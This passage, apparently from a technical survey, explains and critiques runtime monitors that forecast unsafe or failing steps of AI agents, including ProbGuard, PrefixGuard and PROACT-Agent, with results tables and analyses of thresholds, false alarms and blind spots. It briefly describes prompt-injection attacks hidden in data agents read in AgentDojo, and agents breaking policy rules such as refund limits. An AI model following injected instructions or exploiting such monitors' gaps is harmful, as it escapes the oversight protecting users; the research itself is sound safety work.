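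| θ | States with an alarm | Violating runs flagged | Safe runs flagged | Average lead in violating runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | None | 0% | 0% | None |
| 0.7 | A | 100% | 24% | 2.2 steps |
| 0.9 | K and A | 100% | 100% | 3.3 steps |

Raising θ from 0.7 to 0.9 adds about one step of warning and catches no further violations, but it flags every safe run. Even an accurate model would raise these false alarms, because a 37.5% risk in A means that five of every eight alarms there will precede a safe finish. Small changes in θ can have no effect or a very large one, because the monitor here has only two open states and so only two scores to compare with the threshold.

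In the published fork example, the probability of eventually reaching the unsafe state is 0.04 at the start and 0.34 once the fork is in the microwave. If the user accepts a risk of at most 0.05 (θ = 0.95), the monitor raises the alarm when the fork goes in, two steps before the violation, while the agent can still take the fork out.

A real chain may have many more states, so ProbGuard uses PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, to solve the equations. In the 2025 version, recalculating the risk took about 430 milliseconds per decision. But the risk from each state stays the same unless the chain changes, so ProbGuard can calculate all the risks once and look them up during the run. This reduced the delay to 5 to 29 milliseconds for chains of up to 16 states.

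### Deadlines

In the example, the risk in A is 37.5% however long the agent has been away. With a time limit, though, the risk should rise as the deadline approaches. For requirements of the form "after this event, respond within N steps", ProbGuard adds a countdown automaton, which starts a counter when the event occurs, lowers it by one at each step, and switches it off if the required response comes in time. The counter's value becomes part of the state, so the chain can have a different risk for each number of steps left.

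One of the traffic laws in the driving tests provides an example. When the light ahead is yellow and the car is close to the stop line, the car must slow to below 0.5 km/h within two time steps. Suppose that at each step there is a 60% chance that it does so:

| Moment | Counter, if the car hasn't slowed | Risk of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| The light turns yellow | 2 steps left | 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% |
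| One step later | 1 step left | 40% |
| Two steps later | 0 steps left | Violation has occurred |

At θ = 0.7, the monitor raises the alarm with one step left, when the probability of staying safe has fallen from 84% to 60%. The monitor must not restart the countdown if the light is still yellow at the second step, because the first deadline still applies.

The 2025 version of ProbGuard had no such counter. For timed traffic laws, it checked the last 100 time frames and added a predicate recording whether the car had already broken the law. That predicate shows that a deadline has passed, but not that one is near.

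Adding a counter makes the chain larger. Counting the kitchen limit in minutes would split the single state "away" into ten, each with its own probabilities to estimate from the same recorded runs. Few of those runs may have reached minute 9, where an accurate estimate matters most.

### The driving tests

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested ProbGuard on Apollo, a driving system that is not a language model, in seven simulated scenarios that lead to a collision or a breach of traffic law. The tests measured how well ProbGuard predicted these safety violations, not whether an intervention prevented them.

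The threshold θ was the maximum acceptable risk in the 2025 version and is the minimum acceptable probability of staying safe in the current one. The table below lists the 2025 warning leads, converted to the current definition of θ, with the false-alarm rates added.

| Scenario | Requirement | Lead at θ = 0.3 | Lead at θ = 0.5 | Lead at θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Traffic law 38 | No alarm | 1.00 s | 15.84 s |
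| 2 | Traffic law 51 | No alarm | 0.01 s | 15.16 s |
| 3 | No collision | 0.35 s | 1.76 s | 23.87 s |
| 4 | Traffic law 51 | No alarm | 6.04 s | 21.07 s |
| 5 | Traffic law 51 | No alarm | 13.41 s | 13.41 s |
| 6 | No collision | No alarm | 23.02 s | 38.66 s |
| 7 | Traffic law 53 | No alarm | 0.77 s | 0.77 s |
| **Safe runs flagged** | | **0%** | **75%** | **100%** |

According to the abstract of the 2025 version, ProbGuard predicted 100% of violations, up to 38.66 seconds ahead. Both results are for θ = 0.7, where the monitor also flagged every safe run. At θ = 0.3 it raised no false alarms, but it missed six of the seven violations and predicted the other 0.35 seconds ahead, in which time a car at 30 km/h travels about three metres.

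The middle setting caught all seven violations and passed a quarter of the safe runs, so its scores carry some information. But its median lead time was 1.76 seconds, and in three scenarios the lead time was one second or less.

The published probabilities for scenario 3, a left turn across oncoming traffic, help explain these results. With nothing ahead, the estimated chance of an eventual collision is 47.15% when the car is almost stationary and 41.58% when it is moving faster. The chance rises to 56.78% when the car is moving and an oncoming vehicle with right of way is ahead. The corresponding chances of staying safe are about 53%, 58% and 43%. All three are below 0.7, so a monitor with that threshold raises an alarm even when the road is empty. At θ = 0.5, it raises an alarm only in the third situation, which is more sensible.

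The estimated 42% risk of collision is much higher than the risk in an ordinary left turn because each chain was built from a single scenario that an earlier tool had found to produce violations. The probabilities therefore describe repeated runs of a dangerous situation. Anyone using the monitor in normal traffic would need a chain based on normal traffic, with much lower risks, and would have to choose θ again.

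### The household tests

The household tests did use a language-model agent, which carried out tasks in a simulated home. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues ran it without a monitor, with AgentSpec's fixed rules, and with ProbGuard. After an alarm, ProbGuard either stopped the run or re-prompted the agent by sending its model a warning about the risk and a request to reconsider. In the table, "Unsafe" runs reached an unsafe state, and "Completed" runs reached the goal, whether or not they were also unsafe.

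| Monitor | Response to an alarm | Unsafe runs | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| AgentSpec | Fixed rules | 19.79% | 59.38% |
| ProbGuard, θ = 0.3 | Stop | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| ProbGuard, θ = 0.5 | Stop | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| ProbGuard, θ = 0.7 | Stop | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| ProbGuard, θ = 0.9 | Stop | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| ProbGuard, θ = 0.9 | Re-prompt | 14.07% | 47.74% |

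Stopping at θ = 0.9 nearly eliminated unsafe runs, but the agent then finished only about one task in ten. Some of the tasks it no longer finished would have been completed by an unsafe route, but these can't account for the whole drop. Stopping reduced completion by 48.96 percentage points, while at most 40.63% of runs without a monitor were both completed and unsafe. If the two sets of runs are comparable, stopping prevented safe completion in at least 8 runs in 100, and the true number may be much higher.

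Re-prompting at the same threshold let far more tasks finish and still prevented about two-thirds of the unsafe runs. ProbGuard compares less well with AgentSpec than the headline results suggest. At θ = 0.3 and θ = 0.5 with stopping, ProbGuard had more unsafe runs and fewer completed ones than AgentSpec's fixed rules. With re-prompting, it had 5.7 points fewer unsafe runs than AgentSpec but 11.6 points fewer completed ones. AgentSpec did not reduce the number of completed tasks. On these numbers, AgentSpec, the simpler system, is better for a user who would accept half the original violations to have a working robot.

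The abstract of the 2025 version reports 80.4% completion with re-prompting. This is the 47.74% completion rate with re-prompting divided by the agent's 59.38% rate without a monitor, so it measures how much of the agent's normal performance remained. The same paper reports that ProbGuard used 12.05% fewer language-model tokens than AgentSpec when both stopped the agent after an alarm. Stopping earlier saves tokens, so this result doesn't show that ProbGuard uses fewer tokens to complete a task.

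### What the guarantee covers

ProbGuard comes with a mathematical guarantee of the kind known as "probably approximately correct", or PAC. Let p be the true probability that the agent, described by the chosen predicates, reaches an unsafe state, and let p̂ be the estimate from the learned chain. With enough recorded runs,

Pr(|p̂ − p| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the estimate will be within five percentage points of the true value at least 99% of the time if the chain is rebuilt repeatedly from fresh sets of recordings. The bound covers only the accuracy of the estimate, so it can hold even for an agent that violates the rule in half its runs. It also doesn't show whether re-prompting works.

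The margin also affects the choice of threshold. A state with an estimated 0.72 chance of staying safe passes at θ = 0.7, although the true chance might be 0.67. A user who needs a true minimum of 0.7 should set θ at 0.75.

The number of recordings needed depends on the number of states and on how varied the moves from each state are. In 2025, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues worked through an example with ten states, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. The records contained 400 steps from one state, a fifth of which led to the most common next state. The formula required about 1,087 steps from that state, so they would have needed to collect more.

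Small errors in single steps can also grow over a long run. Suppose that at each step an agent waits with probability 98%, finishes safely with probability 1% and commits a violation with probability 1%. The eventual risk of a violation is 50%. If the true probabilities are 97% for waiting, 1% for finishing safely and 2% for a violation, the eventual risk is 67%, so an error of one percentage point in the step probabilities shifts the forecast by 17 points. The proof in the current version accounts for this by calculating the factor by which the learned chain magnifies errors, and the number of steps it requires grows with the square of that factor.

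The experiments used 30 recorded runs, so each run would need about 36 steps from a single state to supply 1,087 in total. A household task has only a dozen steps. Driving logs contain many more time frames per run, but consecutive frames are nearly identical, and the bound counts each one as new evidence. At this level of precision, the guarantee describes what the method could achieve with more data and doesn't certify the published results.

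More data wouldn't remove two other sources of error. One is a poor choice of predicates. In the stove example, suppose that half of the agent's absences involve a second errand, and that the risk is 70% with a second errand and 5% without. A chain with no predicate for second errands assigns the average risk, 37.5%, to both cases. A million recorded runs would make that average very precise, but at θ = 0.7 the monitor would still raise an alarm in both cases. With the extra predicate, it would raise an alarm only when there is a second errand. The bound measures only the difference between the learned chain and a perfect chain with the same states, so it doesn't include the error caused by a missing predicate.

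The other source of error is that an agent's behaviour can depend on its history. An agent whose user has just told it never to leave the stove unattended may have the same bit vector as one that received no such warning, yet it will probably behave differently. An agent that has already failed twice at a step may try something more drastic on the third attempt. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues call their statistical assumptions idealised, but defend them by pointing out that each simulated run starts afresh with a new task and setting. This makes the runs independent of one another, but a step can still depend on what happened earlier in the same run. A developer can add predicates for important past events, though each one can double the number of states.

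The recordings must also come from the agent that the monitor will watch. If a company replaces the underlying model or rewrites its instructions, the old counts may no longer apply.

### Unreliable facts in software agents

Household robots and driving software do not closely resemble agents that handle email or write code. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues left such agents out of the 2025 tests, arguing that violations should be easier to predict in benchmarks like AgentDojo, which have fixed goals and predictable tools. That may be true of the benchmarks, but in daily use every request can be different. The 2025 version needs a separate chain for each task or setting, and an email agent that receives a new kind of request has no recorded runs from which to build one.

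The relevant facts are also harder to establish in office work than in a simulator, which can report with certainty whether a fork is in a microwave. To tell whether a document contains personal information, a monitor has to rely on a detector that makes mistakes. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) address this problem for policies written in a formal language in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*. Suppose one program removes personal details from a document, a second checks the result, and each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, both programs fail in 1% of cases. But if the same odd formatting defeats both, the figure could be as high as 10%. Their method computes an upper limit on the probability of a policy violation that holds however the errors are related.

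Solko-Breslin and colleagues report a better balance between security and usefulness than earlier methods on standard tests of terminal and tool-calling agents, which are closer to office and coding work than ProbGuard's tests. However, the uncertainty in the example is about facts about the document, not what the agent will do next. A forecasting monitor for an email agent would have to handle both kinds of uncertainty.

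### Updating the model during operation

ProbGuard learns its chain before the agent starts work. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) proposes learning the model while the agent runs, so that the probabilities can change with the agent's behaviour. AgentGuard records each tool call as a move from one state to another, updates its counts, and periodically sends the revised model to Storm, a model checker similar to PRISM. If a probability crosses a limit the user has set, AgentGuard can alert a person or trigger an automatic response.

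The model is a Markov decision process, which separates the agent's chosen action from its outcome. For a coding agent, running the tests is an action, while "passed", "failed" and "timed out" are possible outcomes. Koohestani demonstrated the system with RepairAgent, a language-model agent that looks for bugs and fixes them using 14 tools. Its states include "collect information" and "try to fix the bug". The model checker can estimate the chance of a successful repair, the expected number of cycles before the run ends, or the chance that the agent never writes a fix. A very high expected number of cycles may mean that the agent is stuck in a loop.

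All three quantities concern task failure or cost, not safety violations. The same calculation would work for an unsafe state if a developer defined one, but the paper contains no such test. It is a proof of concept and reports no prediction accuracy, false-alarm rate or number of prevented failures.

AgentGuard's query for the maximum probability of success can overstate how often an agent will succeed, because in a Markov decision process the maximum assumes the best possible choice of actions. Suppose one tool leads to a successful fix 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, and the agent chooses the worse tool in three cases out of four. Its actual success rate is 35%, but the maximum is 80%. To forecast the agent's behaviour, the monitor must account for how often it chooses each action. For safety, the maximum probability of a violation is a useful worst case, though it may be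 far higher than the risk from the agent's usual behaviour.

A monitor that learns during operation also has little or nothing to count at first. Developers still have to define the states by hand, and Koohestani notes that repeatedly checking the whole model could become slow for complex agents.

### Forecasting errors in reasoning

*ProMAS* (Xinkui Zhao, Sai Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses no handwritten states. The system monitors several language-model agents working on a problem together and tries to identify the step where the first reasoning mistake occurs. Such a mistake may cause the task to fail, but it isn't a safety violation.

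ProMAS uses a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to turn the conversation so far into a list of numbers. It subtracts the list for the previous step from the list for the current one, which gives a measure of how the latest message changed the conversation. A clustering program then sorts these changes into a limited number of types. The types take the place of ProbGuard's bit vectors, and ProMAS counts how often one type follows another in failed and in successful runs. Apart from smoothing, the risk of a move from type i to type j is the share of its occurrences that came from failed runs:

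λᵢⱼ = (failedᵢⱼ + ε) / (failedᵢⱼ + successfulᵢⱼ + β)

Here ε and β are small smoothing constants, and this ε has nothing to do with the one in the PAC bound.

Before an agent writes its next message, a trained predictor estimates the probability of each type of change that could follow. If one type has an 80% probability and a risk of 75%, and another has a 20% probability and a risk of 10%, the combined risk is 62%. ProMAS raises an alarm when the combined risk is above a base level and has just risen sharply, or when it passes a higher limit. It checks for a sharp rise because the estimated risk tends to drift upwards in long conversations even if nothing is wrong. Each forecast covers only the next message.

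The test used Who&When, a collection of multi-agent runs in which annotators marked the first mistake. An answer counts as correct only if it names that exact step.

| Method | Share of the run read, on average | First mistake located exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 14.36% |
| MASC, which checks each completed step | 42.19% | 21.62% |
| ProMAS | 26.79% | 22.97% |
| AgenTracer, which reads the finished log | 100% | 31.89% |

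ProMAS named the wrong step, or none, in more than three-quarters of the runs. Its lead over MASC is only two runs, assuming a test set of 148 runs (101 generated automatically and 47 written by hand), which fits the reported percentages. Even that lead is uncertain, because the ProMAS paper gives two scores for the handwritten runs, 19.14% in one table and 14.89% in another. The overall score of 22.97% fits the higher figure. With the lower one, it would be 21.62%, the same as for MASC.

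The average share of the run that ProMAS read includes runs where it raised an alarm at the wrong step. An alarm before any mistake lowers this average just as a correct early alarm does, so a low average is not an advantage in itself. Every run in the test contains a mistake, so the results also don't show how often ProMAS would interrupt a group of agents that was reasoning correctly.

The most useful evidence comes from comparing ProMAS with versions that lack one part, using the automatically generated runs. The full system located 24.75% of the mistakes. This fell to 16.83% when it used the state of the conversation instead of the change from one step to the next. A plain classifier, trained to recognise mistakes without modelling the sequence, also scored 16.83%. The order of events therefore helped to locate errors on this small test, but the accuracy is too low for a guard that stops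 the run at every alarm.

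## How can a monitor learn warning signs from unfinished runs?

ProbGuard forecasts violations with a Markov chain whose states a developer has to define by hand. A monitor can instead learn from recorded runs which patterns tend to come before a bad ending. But a test or a reviewer usually judges a run only once it is over, so the record contains a single verdict, such as "task failed" or "unsafe", while the monitor has to produce a score after every step. Its developers therefore need a way to turn that verdict into a training target for each step.

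### Three ways to label a run

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice from Northgate Supplies. The payment system also lists a different firm, Northgate Services.

`open_invoice(204)` → `find_payee("Northgate")` → `select_payee("Northgate Services")` → `pay(1800)` → `email_supplier("Paid")`

The supplier replies that no money has arrived, and the run ends. The agent has failed its task and broken the rule against paying the wrong firm, so the run is bad on either measure. The table shows what a monitor would learn from this run under each labelling method, where 1 means bad and 0 means good.

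| Step | What happened | Final outcome, horizon of 2 steps | Final outcome, no horizon | First unsafe step | Whole-run label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invoice opened | 0 | 1 | 0 | No target |
| 2 | Two payees found | 0 | 1 | 0 | No target |
| 3 | Wrong payee selected | 1 | 1 | 1 | No target |
| 4 | Wrong firm paid | 1 | 1 | Discarded | No target |
| 5 | Supplier reports no payment | 1 | 1 | Discarded | 1 for the run as a whole |

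Labeling every step with the run's final outcome takes little extra work, because many test suites already check whether the agent did its job. Without a horizon, every step of a bad run is labeled 1, even opening the invoice, which the agent also does in every good run. These labels can still train a monitor to forecast risk. If 30% of the runs that begin by opening an invoice end badly, the labels for that step average 0.3, and the monitor learns to put the risk at 30%.

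With a horizon of two steps, the labels turn to 1 when at most two steps remain in a bad run. In the example this happens at step 3, which is the right place only by luck, because the horizon is measured from the end of the run, and the end may be far from the mistake. If the agent had gone on to file a receipt, update a spreadsheet and close a ticket, the 1s would have moved to steps 6 to 8, and the payment to the wrong firm would have been labeled as good.

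Marking the first unsafe step teaches the monitor when to stop the agent. This takes more work, since a person or a model has to read each run, and reviewers may disagree. One might choose step 2, where the agent should have asked which Northgate the user meant, and another might choose step 4, when the money moved. A monitor trained this way is a prefix classifier. If step 4 is marked, the monitor learns to output 0 after step 2, even if agents often go on to pick the wrong firm.

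Reviewers can also label every risky step in a finished run by type of risk, as in *HINTBench* (2026), a test set of agent mistakes made without any attacker. Steps 3 and 4 could then both receive labels. Labeling every risky step suits an investigation after the event, while a guard that ends the run at the first danger needs only the first label.

With whole-run labels, nobody has to mark a particular step in the run. The monitor scores each step, and the training program combines the scores, for instance by taking the highest, and compares the result with the run's label. This training doesn't reward the monitor for raising its score at the right moment, because a monitor that scored every bad run 0.9 from the first step would match the labels perfectly.

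### How PrefixGuard turns a run into a risk score

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a run's final outcome to label its earlier steps. The monitor forecasts task failure, not safety violations. Its training data record only whether the agent completed the task, so a run that succeeds by breaking a rule counts as good.

PrefixGuard scores a step after the tool returns its result. A parser first sorts the raw log entry into a record with seven fields: metadata, a shortened observation, the action, the tool, its arguments, the result and the status. For step 3 of the invoice run, the tool would be `select_payee` and the argument "Northgate Services". Log formats differ, so a language model proposed how to map entries to these fields once for each set of runs, using twelve sample steps. Huang and colleagues then left the mapping unchanged, and no language model runs during monitoring.

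The program next converts the record into a list of 4,096 numbers, which give more weight to words and word pairs that are frequent in this step but rare elsewhere. A small neural network assigns the list to one of 16 event types, or 32 for the largest data set. The network learns these types during training by grouping steps in whatever way helps to predict failure, so two quite different tool calls can end up in the same type.

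The events then go to a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network that keeps a short list of numbers as its memory and updates it after each step:

hₜ = GRU(eₜ, hₜ₋₁)

rₜ = σ(w · hₜ + b)

Here eₜ holds the probabilities of the event types at step t, hₜ is the memory, and rₜ is the risk score. The monitor learns the weights w and b, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The score depends on the previous memory hₜ₋₁, so the same event can produce different scores after different histories. The memory has only 16 or 32 numbers however long the run gets, so scoring the five-hundredth step takes no more computation than scoring the first.

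For a run of T steps, the training target at step t is

pₜ = 1 if the run fails and T − t ≤ H, and 0 otherwise

where H is the horizon. Huang and colleagues trained a separate monitor for each value of H, from three steps up to no limit at all (H = ∞).

### Setting the threshold on successful runs

PrefixGuard sets its alarm threshold by conformal calibration, a statistical method that uses runs kept out of training. For each successful run in this set, the program records the highest score that the run reached at any step, since one step above the threshold is enough to set off an alarm. It sorts these n peak scores from lowest to highest and places the threshold just above number k:

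k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

The brackets mean "round up", and α is the false-alarm rate the user will accept. With 19 successful runs and α = 10%, k is 18. The threshold goes just above the 18th-lowest peak, so only one of the 19 runs would have caused an alarm. With the same α and eight runs or fewer, k is larger than n, and the monitor never raises an alarm because there are too few runs to guarantee a false-alarm rate of 10% or less.

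If a future successful run comes from the same source as the calibration runs, the chance that it sets off a false alarm is at most α. This limit applies to the whole run, so it already accounts for small per-step errors adding up over a long task. But it holds only on average across possible calibration sets, and a particular set can give a higher rate. The limit also no longer holds when the agent changes, and it doesn't cover how many failures the monitor will catch.

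### What PrefixGuard predicted

Huang and colleagues tested the monitor on recorded runs from four benchmarks, which together cover 17 agent programs and 39 language models. WebArena has tasks on websites, τ²-Bench has customer service conversations, SkillsBench has varied tasks for agents equipped with written skills, and TerminalBench has command-line tasks. The comparison column shows results for the strongest competing monitor, a recurrent network that receives only each tool's name and status. All figures concern task failure.

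| Benchmark | Horizon | AUPRC | Best competitor | Random scores | Recall | False-alarm rate | Warning lead, as share of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 3 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 51% | 7.4% | 4% |
| | ∞ | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 66% | 9.1% | 40% |
| τ²-Bench | 3 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.09 | 99.7% | 12.3% | 17% |
| | ∞ | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 88% | 10.8% | 55% |
| SkillsBench | 3 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.09 | 74% | 9.0% | 6% |
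| | ∞ | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 70% | 10.1% | 56% |
| TerminalBench | 3 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.07 | 96% | 9.5% | 22% |
| | ∞ | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 88% | 10.9% | 62% |

PrefixGuard's AUPRC, averaged over all the horizons tested, exceeded the best competitor's by margins ranging from 12.0 points on TerminalBench to 21.9 points on WebArena. Average recall ranged from 56.1% on WebArena to 93.0% on τ²-Bench.

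The target false-alarm rate was 10%. On τ²-Bench, the actual rate exceeded this at every horizon and reached 13.1% at H = 5. All six horizons used the same calibration runs, so a single unlucky draw may explain all six results. An operator should still expect to miss the target by a few percentage points.

The leads at H = 3 are short. On WebArena, where runs average nine steps, the average lead is 4% of the run, or less than half a step, although this counts every missed failure as a lead of zero. Removing the horizon moves the first alarm earlier, to around the middle of the run, but often lowers recall somewhat.

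PrefixGuard's short-horizon results have a weakness that AUPRC does not show. A competing detector uses principal component analysis, an old statistical technique, to flag runs with an unusual mix of tool calls. On SkillsBench it caught every failed run, with a false-alarm rate of 9.9% and a lead of 6.3%. PrefixGuard at H = 3 caught 74% of failed runs, with a lead of 5.9%. The simpler detector did better on that benchmark for an operator who wants any warning before the end, even though PrefixGuard ranked individual steps far more accurately. Only PrefixGuard's longer horizons gave a much earlier alarm.

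Huang and colleagues also tested what gives PrefixGuard its advantage. When they removed the event types and gave the recurrent network the text features directly, the AUPRC rose by 0.4 to 2.4 points, so the event types make prediction slightly worse. A network that averaged the text of all the steps so far, ignoring their order, matched or beat PrefixGuard in 15 of 24 settings. Order mattered most at short horizons on WebArena and SkillsBench, where it added about six points at H = 3. Most of the gain over the competitors therefore comes from reading the full content of each step and training on outcomes.

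Every task in the test set also appears in the training set, in runs by the same pool of agents. Part of a monitor's score could therefore come from recognising tasks that agents usually fail, especially with no horizon, where it must predict the final outcome from the first steps. Huang and colleagues state that they have not measured performance on new tasks or new agents. Performance on new tasks matters a great deal for an email agent that receives different requests every day.

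### A language model as judge

For comparison, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large language model, to estimate the same three-step risk for 200 prefixes from each benchmark, without giving it any training examples.

| | WebArena | τ²-Bench | SkillsBench | TerminalBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| PrefixGuard | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

The judge was no better than random on SkillsBench and needed a call to a large model at each step. But the question put it at a disadvantage, because the correct answer was "yes" only if the run would fail and end within three steps. A judge that answered "yes" after spotting a hopeless repair attempt ten steps before the agent gave up would have been marked wrong. PrefixGuard could learn from thousands of past runs when agents on each benchmark tend to stop. The result is good evidence that prompting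 can't replace training for predicting failure within three steps, but weak evidence about whether a language model can recognise a run in trouble.

### What the extracted automaton adds

The event types are useful for building a finite automaton, which PrefixGuard does. This automaton is like the three-state one for private files, but a program builds it from data. The program replaces each step with its most likely event type and arranges the training runs in a tree, where runs that begin alike share a branch. It then merges branches when similar shares of their runs fail within the horizon and the same next event leads to similar risks. The resulting automata average 5 to 32 states, depending on the benchmark and horizon, and keep about 91% of the recurrent network's AUPRC. *Automata from Agent Traces* describes similarly small automata, with 7 to 43 states, built from twelve public collections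 of agent runs.

A developer can follow a run through the states to see where it went wrong. In one pair of τ²-Bench runs, a customer can't send picture messages. Both agents begin with the same checks. The first then discovers that the phone is on a 2G network, changes the setting and restores the service. The second repeats its repairs without changing the network setting, then hands the problem over. At step 13 of 20, the second run enters a state with an estimated 97% risk of failure within three steps, while the successful run stays in a low-risk state.

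The automaton also works alongside written rules. Huang and colleagues wrote five rules for a retail assistant, such as "cancel an order only while it is pending" and "refund only to the original payment method or the customer's gift card". They checked 359 runs and found violations in 21 of the 265 that completed their task (8%) and 19 of the 94 that failed (20%). In five of the 21 completed runs with violations, the shop's software never rejected a call, so its built-in checks were looser than the shop's policy.

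PrefixGuard's risk score would not have found these 21 runs, because they ended in success and a perfect forecast of task failure would have stayed low throughout. The handwritten rules detected them, and the researchers confirmed each case in the original log, so an ordinary rule checker could have flagged the same runs. The automaton is useful for measuring how rule-breaking relates to failure. In one of its states, the risk of failure within three steps is 14%. Adding a rule that the agent must look something up between any two changes splits this state into three. The risk is 10% for agents that are following the rule, 16% for those that have just made a change and not yet looked anything up, and 31% for those that have broken the rule.

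The automaton is a less reliable alarm than the recurrent network. It has so few states that many successful runs can pass through the riskiest one. A threshold that stays within the 10% limit then has to exclude even that state, and as a result some automata never raised an alarm on WebArena.

### PROACT-Agent and the first unsafe prefix

Jia and colleagues use the second labelling method to train a guard that recognises the first point at which the agent should stop. Their labels concern safety, so a harmless failure counts as good. They took recorded runs from four existing safety data sets and used every prefix of each run as a training example. The invoice run would give six examples: the request alone, the request plus step 1, and so on up to the complete run.

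Language models supply the labels in three stages:

1. In a run already known to be unsafe, Qwen3-32B looks for the earliest prefix at which the agent should stop. The program drops everything after it.
2. Four models vote on each remaining prefix. If they all agree, their answer becomes the label. If they don't, a fifth model, GLM-5.1, reads the run and the conflicting votes and decides.
3. The program finds the first prefix with an unsafe label and discards all later ones.

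Suppose Qwen3-32B picks the prefix that ends with the payment, but the committee already considers the run unsafe once the agent has selected the wrong payee. The guard then trains on three safe prefixes from before the selection and the unsafe prefix that ends with it, so the training data doesn't include the payment.

Jia and colleagues discard the prefixes after the first unsafe one for two reasons. A guard that stops a run at step 3 never receives step 4. They also found runs in existing data sets whose labels return to "safe" after an unsafe step, which would teach a guard that danger passes by itself. However, if a guard misses the first unsafe prefix, it has no training examples of what comes next. The data also cannot include recoveries, such as an agent correcting a wrong payee before paying, even though the agent is then safe again.

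The resulting data set, PROACT-Bench, has 155,780 labelled prefixes. Half are Chinese versions of the English ones, with local services in place of foreign ones. When the original logs lacked the agent's reasoning, Qwen3-32B wrote a plausible explanation for each action. Jia and colleagues used the data to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small language model. The fine-tuned model labels each prefix and, if the prefix is unsafe, gives a reason for stopping.

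The guard was tested in two ways. In the easier test, training and test runs came from all four sources, but no original run contributed to both sets. In the harder test, the guard was trained on runs from two sources and tested on runs from the other two. TS-Guard is the guard from *ToolSafe*, and Qwen3Guard is a general filter for harmful text.

| Guard | F1, all four sources | F1, unseen sources | Exact boundary, unseen sources | Safe prefixes blocked before the boundary, unseen sources |
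|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROACT-Agent | 96.34% | 91.46% | 90.63% | 3.96% |
| TS-Guard | 84.70% | 72.29% | 60.42% | 20.54% |
| Qwen3Guard | 91.20% | 71.38% | 57.99% | 22.52% |

In 90.63% of unsafe runs from unseen sources, PROACT-Agent let every safe prefix pass and stopped at the right one. It also blocked far fewer safe prefixes on the way than the other two guards. However, the test favours PROACT-Agent. The same committee labelled the training and test runs, and neither rival was retrained on those labels, so part of the gap reflects differences in where each guard draws the line between safe and unsafe. TS-Guard is also normally used to judge an action before it runs, whereas here it had to judge whether an agent should continue after seeing a result. Jia and colleagues have not systematically checked the labelled boundaries with human reviewers, so the 90.63% measures agreement with other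 models.

A smaller experiment compared the training methods directly. When the researchers trained the guard on completed runs instead of prefixes, its recall on a mixed test fell from 95.68% to 92.74% and its F1 from 94.40% to 93.20%. Training on prefixes helped, but the guard trained on completed runs still recognised most unsafe prefixes. The experiment didn't measure whether that guard stopped runs at the right moment, which is where whole-run labels should do worst.

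### Stopping attacks in AgentDojo

PROACT-Agent was also tested with a live agent, based on Qwen3-32B, in AgentDojo's simulated bank, travel agency, Slack workspace and office. Attackers hide instructions in the data the agent reads. Without a guard, 2,173 of the 10,439 attacks succeeded (20.82%). PROACT-Agent reduced that to 42 (0.40%), all in the travel agency.

The guard acts only after a tool result has returned. That is early enough in the invoice example, where the agent selects the payee in one call and pays in another. If a single call did both, the guard would detect the mistake only after the agent had paid.

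The guard also stopped 7 of 97 runs that contained no attack, or 7.2%. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 14%. Jia and colleagues report that the guard stopped at exactly the first unsafe step in 99.08% of cases, but this figure counts only exact stops and complete misses, leaving out runs that the guard stopped too early or too late.

### TRACES: reading an observer model's activations

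TRACES scores a run while it is still in progress. TRACE, a separate system with a nearly identical name, evaluates a run as a whole.

*TRACES* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses whole-run labels. A second language model, the observer, reads the agent's record and, at each step, computes lists of numbers that encode what it has read, called activations or hidden representations. TRACES uses these numbers as input instead of a written opinion from the observer. It learns recurring features from them and tracks how the features change over the run to estimate whether the run is heading towards unsafe behaviour.

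This approach can use information in a model's activations that the model would leave out of a short answer, and it doesn't require anyone to label individual steps. Li and colleagues report that TRACES improved both the classification of complete runs and the early separation of safe runs from unsafe ones on several agent safety benchmarks. Early separation is the harder test because the training labels don't mark when a run became dangerous. Li and colleagues also suggest that the risk estimates from TRACES could help train safer agents.

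### TRACE: compressing a long run

*TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem: a few warning signs can get lost in a long record. It uses two language models, a Compressor and a Reader. The Compressor reads the whole run followed by 16 query tokens, which are extra inputs whose values are learned during training. Its internal numbers at those 16 positions form a summary of the risk. The Reader then receives the full run and this summary, and outputs the probability that the run is unsafe.

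The Reader also gets the original text because compression loses detail. The summary might preserve that an agent chose between two similar payees early on and paid one of them much later, while the original text still contains their exact names. Training uses one safe-or-unsafe label per run. It adjusts only the query tokens, some small layers added to the Compressor and the Reader's final output layer, leaving the underlying models unchanged.

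Hong and colleagues tested TRACE with four base models on three collections of agent runs. It had the highest accuracy in all twelve combinations, by up to 12.6 points over the strongest alternative. These are the results with Qwen3-8B as the base model:

| Method | ASSEBench | Pre-Ex-Bench | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 80.17% | 90.49% | 92.39% |
| MAGE, which keeps written notes | 83.14% | 90.87% | 92.56% |
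| TRACE | 91.57% | 92.06% | 93.40% |

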